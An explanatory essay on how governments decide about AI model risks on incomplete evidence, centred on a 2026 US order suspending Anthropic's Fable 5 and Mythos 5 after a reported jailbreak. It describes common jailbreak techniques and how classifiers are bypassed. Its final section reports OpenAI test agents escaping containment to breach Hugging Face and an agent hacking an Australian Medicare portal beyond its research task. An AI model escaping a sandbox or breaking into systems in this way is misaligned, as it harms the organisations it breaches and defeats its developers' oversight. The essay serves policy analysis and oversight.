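# How governments act on incomplete information about the risks of an AI model

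## Who knows what about an AI model's risks

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to restrict an AI model, for instance by ordering its developer to cut off customers, before they know how dangerous it is. The evidence may be a single test report. Experts may disagree about what it means, or officials may keep it secret. The fullest example so far is the US order of June 2026 that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models of the American company Anthropic, offline for 18 days. Much of the subject concerns who holds which facts, and a few terms make that easier to follow.

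### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write prose, answer chemistry questions and find bugs in software. Building a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Hardly anybody outside the developer can therefore afford to rebuild a model to check a claim about it.

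Such a model's useful abilities are often dangerous too. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. Developers therefore add safeguards to keep the model from helping with dangerous tasks. They train it to refuse, limit who may use it, and review past use for signs of abuse. Many also run classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

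A classifier can infer little about who is asking from the text of a request. For Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing a working exploit, low-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign tasks like debugging. The company wants its classifiers to block everything in the first two groups. It also deliberately blocks a large share of the low-risk group, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more honest programmers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 is much wider than for any earlier launch.

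Much can depend on a model's safeguards. Anthropic says the two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Somebody who could switch off all of Fable 5's safeguards would presumably have something close to Mythos 5.

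A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues list some simple ones, such as putting the request in Morse code, asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a separate conversation. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones.

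A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The difference matters because a serious attack usually takes several steps. Someone breaking into a company's network has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, move from one machine to the next and avoid detection. If a narrow jailbreak only gets the model to find flaws, the attacker still needs the skill to do the rest. A universal jailbreak could get the model to help with every step, and the attacker could reuse it on other targets.

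A narrow jailbreak can still be harmful. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating when a narrow technique produces one very severe result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic also has a stake in the distinction, since it argued in June 2026 that a narrow finding was no reason to recall its model.

The last basic term is added capability, which is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Bengio and colleagues call a closely related idea "marginal risk", and Anthropic speaks of "capability gain" or "uplift". Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a real software flaw from December 2021. Suppose somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. In December 2021, the added capability would have been large, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the flaw is famous and every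 security scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak adds nothing. Assessing added capability therefore requires checking what other available tools can do, as well as testing the model.

### What each party normally knows

The developer knows the most, including which data went into the model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of this private, partly for defensible reasons such as trade secrets and security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Once a model is on sale, its developer can see how people use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. But even the developer cannot always predict what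 a newly trained model will do, or trace why it gave a particular answer.

Outside testers, such as specialist firms and academics, see the finished model but little of how it was developed. Much of their work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model fail or misbehave. The results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model is allowed to use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources.

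Fable 5 illustrates that warning. According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government's testing body), private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak as of 12 June 2026. Even if this account is entirely accurate, a universal jailbreak may still exist, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find one eventually.

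The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Governments do much of their testing on terms that keep some or all of the results from the public. A government body can compare several companies' models under the same conditions better than a developer with access only to its own internal systems can. In September 2025 NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced the results of one such comparison in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones through 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary used the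 same announcement to declare that American AI "dominates", so readers had reason to keep in mind that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

CAISI also has a small budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Ministers and White House officials usually rely on reports from testing bodies and security agencies rather than testing models themselves, and they may have intelligence that no developer sees. In the United States, security agencies have gained a larger role. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody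 outside can catch errors, and that the order does not publicly define the "covered frontier models" it is about.

Legislators start with much the same information as the public, but they also have the power to ask for more. The public has the documents that developers publish, chiefly the "system cards" that describe how a company trained and tested a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers deliberately disclosed most of the shared information about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law required it. Other information comes from employees who speak out and from customers, who can test a model once it is on sale but cannot see the internal tests that would put their findings in context.

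### Three kinds of missing information

When people complain that "we don't know enough" about a model, sometimes the developer has the missing information and the government doesn't. Sometimes the executive has it but the legislature or the public doesn't, and sometimes nobody has established it yet. These situations look alike to the person without the information, but they call for different remedies.

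When a developer has information about a model's risks that the government lacks, the remedy is to require the developer to report it. Voluntary promises leave large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' policies for handling severe risks, gave one company half marks for its promise to share information with governments, because the wording relied on "may" and "aim to". The company promised to tell the authorities if it judged for itself that a model posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety, so the decision to report stays with the company, which has the most to lose from reporting.

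The gap between what developers and outsiders know is widest for models that a company uses internally and has not released, since outsiders cannot even try them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose four things about such models: their capabilities, how the company uses them, what safety measures surround them and who is responsible for them. Sensitive details could stay out of the public version. The paper concedes that developers might treat this list as the most they need to disclose. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require developers to share some risk information. However, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) makes the general point that a report is useful only to regulators who can judge it, which is a practical worry for a testing centre with $10 million a year.

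A duty to report risks to the government doesn't inform citizens or Congress if the government withholds what it learns. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems at a two-day event run by NIST and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the finished report. Unnamed sources cited by WIRED said officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

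In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while it continued testing internally, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By August, Congress was asking why the publications had stopped, the Associated Press reports.

The remedy here is a briefing or publication, depending on the content. There are decent reasons not to publish everything. For example, publishing a working jailbreak would let attackers use it. But legislators can hear the details in a closed briefing, and the public can read a version that omits them but still explains how severe the finding is and how the testers reached it.

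A developer can also lack information that the government has. Anthropic says the letter it received in June 2026 gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

Some facts about a model's risks are not known to anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's behavior in tests before release does not reliably predict its behavior in the world. Some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In 2025, several developers added extra safeguards to models they released because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.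 If these developers had been required to report this risk to the government, they could only have said that they didn't know whether the models would help, and a briefing to the legislature could only have repeated that.

Much of the evidence that reaches a government is narrow, meaning that it comes from one or a few tests, sources or incidents, and nobody has yet reproduced it or compared it with other models. More testing can help. Repeating a test shows whether the result can be reproduced, and giving the same task to older and weaker models shows whether the new model adds any capability. To find out whether a model helps people do harm, researchers can run an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with, for example, only the internet. However, no set of tests can anticipate every way in which a model might fail.

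### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers sometimes make decisions before the tests are finished. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may impose measures that are needless, ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report describes this dilemma for AI policy as a whole and recommends no particular policy, but the dilemma applies equally to a decision about one model. An early restriction may take a useful tool away from people who defend hospitals and banks against hackers, and a late restriction may come after an attack has already happened. People also disagree about how much evidence should be enough to act.

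Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma both to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers keep to themselves. When a government must decide this week and the developer or another agency already has the answer, the government only has to wait long enough to ask and check the reply. A government that acts without asking in that situation creates much of the dilemma itself. The decision is harder when nobody has the answer and finding it would take months.

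The risk a model adds can also change over time. As the Log4Shell example shows, a model's added capability shrinks as other tools catch up, so an alarming finding that was correct in spring may be trivial by winter. This is a reason to wait only if no attacker takes advantage of the delay.

It also matters whether a government can still act after a model is released. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it or add a classifier after release. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the copies if officials later find that the model is dangerous.

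## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Customers use Fable 5 over the internet without holding a copy, so Anthropic could switch it off within hours of the government's order on 12 June 2026. Reporters have since seen the three letters the Commerce Department sent the company, and Anthropic has published two long posts about the affair. The content of phone calls between officials and executives is much less certain, because nearly all accounts of them come from unnamed people on one side or the other.

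### Before the release

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026, the company refused a contract that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is challenging in court. Officials deny that this dispute had anything to do with the June order.

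A dispute about foreign access probably matters more. In April Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a dozen American companies so they could find and patch flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (2026), Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction for Fortune, describes how the list of users then grew. About 40 more American companies joined, and the administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited in the article. Other news accounts name a firm, which denies any such link.

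According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this about two weeks before the June order. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, part of the government wanted these controls before anybody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5.

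### The release and Amazon's report, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. The release can't have surprised the government, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but it is unclear whether officials had agreed to it. Two sources close to Anthropic gave different accounts. One told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government did not object.

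An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew somebody could jailbreak the model and released it anyway. Anthropic doesn't dispute that it knew this, and says it warned at launch that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Officials also accuse the company of failing to "honor" the executive order on AI and cybersecurity that the president signed on 2 June. But sharing models before release is voluntary under that order, and agencies had until August to set up the process for assessing them, so it is hard to say what Anthropic had failed to do by 12 June.

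The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 in the days after its launch found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon, who added that Jassy said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models.

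A different source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). If so, the finding reached officials less by accident than the story of the telephone call suggests. Amazon says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

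By Thursday night, officials had Amazon's report. Anthropic says the technique in the report was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fable 5's safeguards should have blocked some of this work, but the model identified a number of vulnerabilities. Anthropic says they were minor and already known.

In its statement of 12 June about the report, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had found flaws. Its post of 30 June added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's own scheme ranks writing a working exploit as high-risk and finding simple flaws as low-risk. The company nevertheless treats the episode as a minor intrusion into its safety margin, involving "routine defensive cybersecurity work". It doesn't explain why the demonstration code doesn't count as high-risk, though perhaps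 the code was too simple.

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day and that the government's response was far out of proportion. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told Sy and Hudgins, in the PBS interview *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, that other security experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted. These opinions support Anthropic's reading of the report, but the experts could not judge any other evidence the government might have.

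The government may have had more than one report. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had all found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Six independent findings like that would have been much better evidence than a single report. But Axios says only that the other five called officials, not that they had found anything themselves, and its sources say that Amazon reached only "portions" of the underlying model. It is still unknown who the five companies were and what they told officials.

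### Friday 12 June

Officials and Anthropic agree that they talked on Friday without reaching a resolution, but they disagree about when the talks began. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull its latest model. Anthropic's side says the decisive contact came at 1pm Eastern time, when someone from the government called to say that the company had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable 5 a national security threat.

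Both accounts could be roughly true. Officials may have argued about the jailbreak in the morning without mentioning export controls, or some of the "hours" may have come after the ultimatum, since the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30pm and the government's letter arrived almost three hours later. Axios reports that the deadline came by telephone, well before the letter, and Anthropic says the written order took effect at once. Some summaries, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead give the impression that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter.

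A day later, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI and crypto czar", gave the best-known version of the government's case on X. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused", he wrote (NewKerala, 2026). Sacks said the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

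A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. According to Nolan, senior White House officials told Politico that they had acted as a last resort, and that Bessent had warned Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

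Sacks's claim that Anthropic would not withdraw the model is better supported than his claim that it would not fix it. Anthropic plainly did not want to withdraw Fable 5, since it kept the model running past the 2:30pm deadline and that evening publicly rejected the idea that a narrow jailbreak justified a recall. Whether it refused to repair the fault depends partly on whether there was a fault. Anthropic's officials told the government that the bypass was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Someone convinced of the danger would hear that as a refusal, but the company could sincerely say that it had refused nothing. Anthropic later dealt with the technique by training a new classifier, which it probably could not have done within the 90-minute deadline, so its practical choice on Friday afternoon was whether to withdraw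 the model.

Anthropic also complains that the government offered only "verbal evidence" of one potential narrow jailbreak. However, Amazon had already told the company about the finding, and by that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It lacked confirmation that this was the right report and that the government had no other evidence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that a specified export now needs a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own employees, because the law treats the release of controlled technology to them as an export (a "deemed export").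 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Miami Herald. Bloomberg, in a report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Presumably both reports are right, and Lutnick named a danger without giving facts to show that these two models posed it. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review, and lawyers have since argued about whether export law covers a model that customers only use remotely.

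Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use either model. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10pm. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### What else the government may have known

On Saturday 13 June the news site Semafor published *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which offered another explanation. According to one person familiar with the matter, the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti adds that it was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation it suspected, and how that organisation had gained access. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations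 about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The claim became stronger as it was retold. Nolan writes that Semafor reported that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, which would mean that an adversary was exploiting the fault in dispute. Albergotti's article, as updated on Saturday evening, mentions only access to Mythos. The suspicion might even concern the South Korean telecommunications firm, since the White House had also described that episode as access by an entity with Chinese ties. Nobody has publicly confirmed or ruled out the connection.

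Still, a worry about foreign access would explain two features of the order better than a jailbreak of Fable 5 does. Lutnick wrote about diversion to foreign military intelligence, and he restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Anthropic protected Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 would not give anyone access to Mythos 5. But officials may have covered both models because they share one underlying system.

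In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, denied that Amazon's warning had been the basis of the order. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

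Kessler's answer leaves it unclear what CAISI had assessed by 12 June. It could have been Amazon's technique, the general capabilities of the underlying model, or the safeguards that CAISI's researchers tested at some stage. Only an assessment of the technique would have shown officials how serious the reported bypass was. Members of Congress had already asked the department for the factual basis of its finding on 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

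### Two weeks of talks

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, were due to meet Commerce officials on Monday, and Axios reported plans for meetings with the CIA and the White House science adviser. Herrera and Nolan understood that these talks had ended by Tuesday without an agreement. But on Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

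It was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report carried by Fortune (2026). According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can currently supply. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Anthropic did change who dealt with the government. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction.

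Some web pages reported that the models returned during these talks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls* (2026) announced that Fable 5 had come back on about 18 June with checks on users' nationality. Another article on the same technology site gave the date as 19 June, but the site withdrew that article three days later. The withdrawal notice, Tech Jacks Solutions' *[Withdrawn] Earlier Report That the Fable 5 API Had Been Restored* (2026), explains that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. Anthropic's own post gives 1 July as the date of Fable 5's return and mentions no nationality checks.

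The first real relaxation of the order came on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Brown that the talks had made "significant progress" and that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The licence requirement no longer applied to organisations on a list attached to the letter, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites press reports that about 100 organisations were on the list. Lutnick kept the right to change its membership at any time. The order still applied to Fable 5.

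The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the government was relying on its control over who used Mythos 5, since it could not control who used a product for the general public. Lutnick told the company that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter, notes that it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns about jailbreaking.

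### The comparison tests and the new classifier

Anthropic had claimed from the first evening that other models could find the same flaws. On 30 June, it published the results of further tests, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Anthropic says that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

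If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report showed practically no capability beyond that of other models on sale at the time. A foreign intelligence service could have got the same outputs from those models, and an American licence requirement for Fable 5 would not have stopped it from using Kimi.

The results have limits, though. Anthropic had a great deal at stake in the tests it ran, and it does not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries "could" find it, but would be much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. By Anthropic's account, the flaws were also already known, so some of the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. That would make them easier for weak models to find than new flaws of the same difficulty.

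The administration could also object that the tests measured the wrong thing. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, the danger lies in the model behind the safeguards, and the technique might extract more than the trivial result Amazon's researchers obtained. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models. Using the same bypass on much harder tasks would test whether Fable 5 could do things that weaker models could not. Anthropic doesn't describe such an experiment, and the government has published no test results. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, but is much less informative about how far a skilled attacker could have taken the technique.

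Anthropic decided to block the technique anyway. It worked with the government to train an improved classifier that stops the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and it says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

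When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. The fix may therefore do little to stop a determined user from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. It does keep Fable 5 from answering the blocked requests, which would matter if officials were right to fear that the bypass led to something more dangerous.

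The only sign of an independent check concerns the safeguards as a whole. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have commented publicly, so this favourable verdict is known only from Anthropic, which benefits from it. CAISI may not have been free to comment, because by 9 June it had received an instruction to stop publishing its assessments. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that the instruction came from the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

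If Anthropic reports CAISI's view accurately, it fits poorly with Kessler's testimony. He pointed to CAISI as the place where the department assesses such risks, yet CAISI apparently thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the order came. Its researchers may have tested those safeguards only after 12 June, or they may have judged the safeguards strong but the underlying model still too dangerous.

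### The settlement

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

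Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day:

- Designated government partners will get expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the testers.
- The company will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
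- The government will see Anthropic's reports on malicious users before the public does.
- Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says the list combines existing work with new proposals, and it had already collaborated with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. This makes it difficult to tell how much the company gave up in return for its models. The three commitments in Lutnick's letter, as reported, also leave much undefined, including what counts as a security risk and how quickly Anthropic must report malicious activity. The trade publication CyberScoop describes the new classifiers as part of the agreement, but press summaries of Lutnick's letter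 do not list them among the commitments, so it is unclear whether Anthropic is free to loosen them later.

Fable 5 was available to users worldwide by 3:30pm on Wednesday 1 July, according to an update in 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return as US lifts Anthropic's export control*. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for more of its US and foreign partners.

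The government has not explained why it considered the models safe to export on 30 June but not on 12 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that BIS updated its evaluation of the diversion risk, but the department has not published it. If the jailbreak was the main concern, the new classifier is a plausible reason for the change. If officials mainly feared that people linked to China were using Mythos, a classifier on Fable 5 would have done little to reassure them, and they must have relied on Anthropic's promises or on something that neither side has disclosed.

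## How a safety concern reaches a government

Officials in Washington heard about the jailbreak of Fable 5 because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. Other warnings come from a model's developer, its victims, outside testers, employees or intelligence services. Each source sees a different part of the problem and has its own reasons to speak up or stay quiet. Two incidents from June and July 2026 are documented well enough to measure how long a warning takes. Both involved OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work through a task on their own for an extended period.

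### Victims

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intruders were agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them with the test.

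A victim can report quickly, as Hugging Face did within three days of the attack's end. It could see what the intruder had done on its servers and which credentials (passwords and access keys) it had taken, but could not tell whose model this was or whether a person was directing it. A government needs to know both, because a criminal using a commercial model calls for a police investigation, while an agent that has escaped from a test calls for questions to its developer. Victims also have a reason to keep quiet, since reporting a break-in tells a company's customers that its security failed.

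OpenAI took longer to discover its own part, as the dates in its technical report on the incident show. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking test but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service that supplies software packages. They repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

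On 17 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its role through this request. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

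That was seven days after the attack ended and about eight weeks after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day, so nearly all of the delay came from its failure to recognise what it was seeing. Law enforcement had the victim's report at least four days before OpenAI had anything to report.

### Developers

Some victims of a breach never notice it. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline drawn from government emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved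 both public and non-public files.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the American date of the intrusion. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 of those days. It attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

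OpenAI wrote in the email that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had used it to read parts of internal program files, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A developer can give this much detail because it has the agent's own record of its actions.

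But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address where the public reports security flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, later admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff found the email on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the claim on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw and rated the incident "low" in impact. That day they also told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on Saturday, nine days after the email.

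The low rating made sense for a leak of health statistics, but this was also believed to be the first time an AI agent had broken into a government system without anybody telling it to. The agency's head of cybersecurity said his team had concentrated on verifying the flaw, limiting the damage and searching for other intrusions, and he had not yet contacted the AI Safety Institute. A developer's report can mislead in this way even if every statement in it is true, because a security team that reads about a hole in its own server may repair the server without asking what else the model might do.

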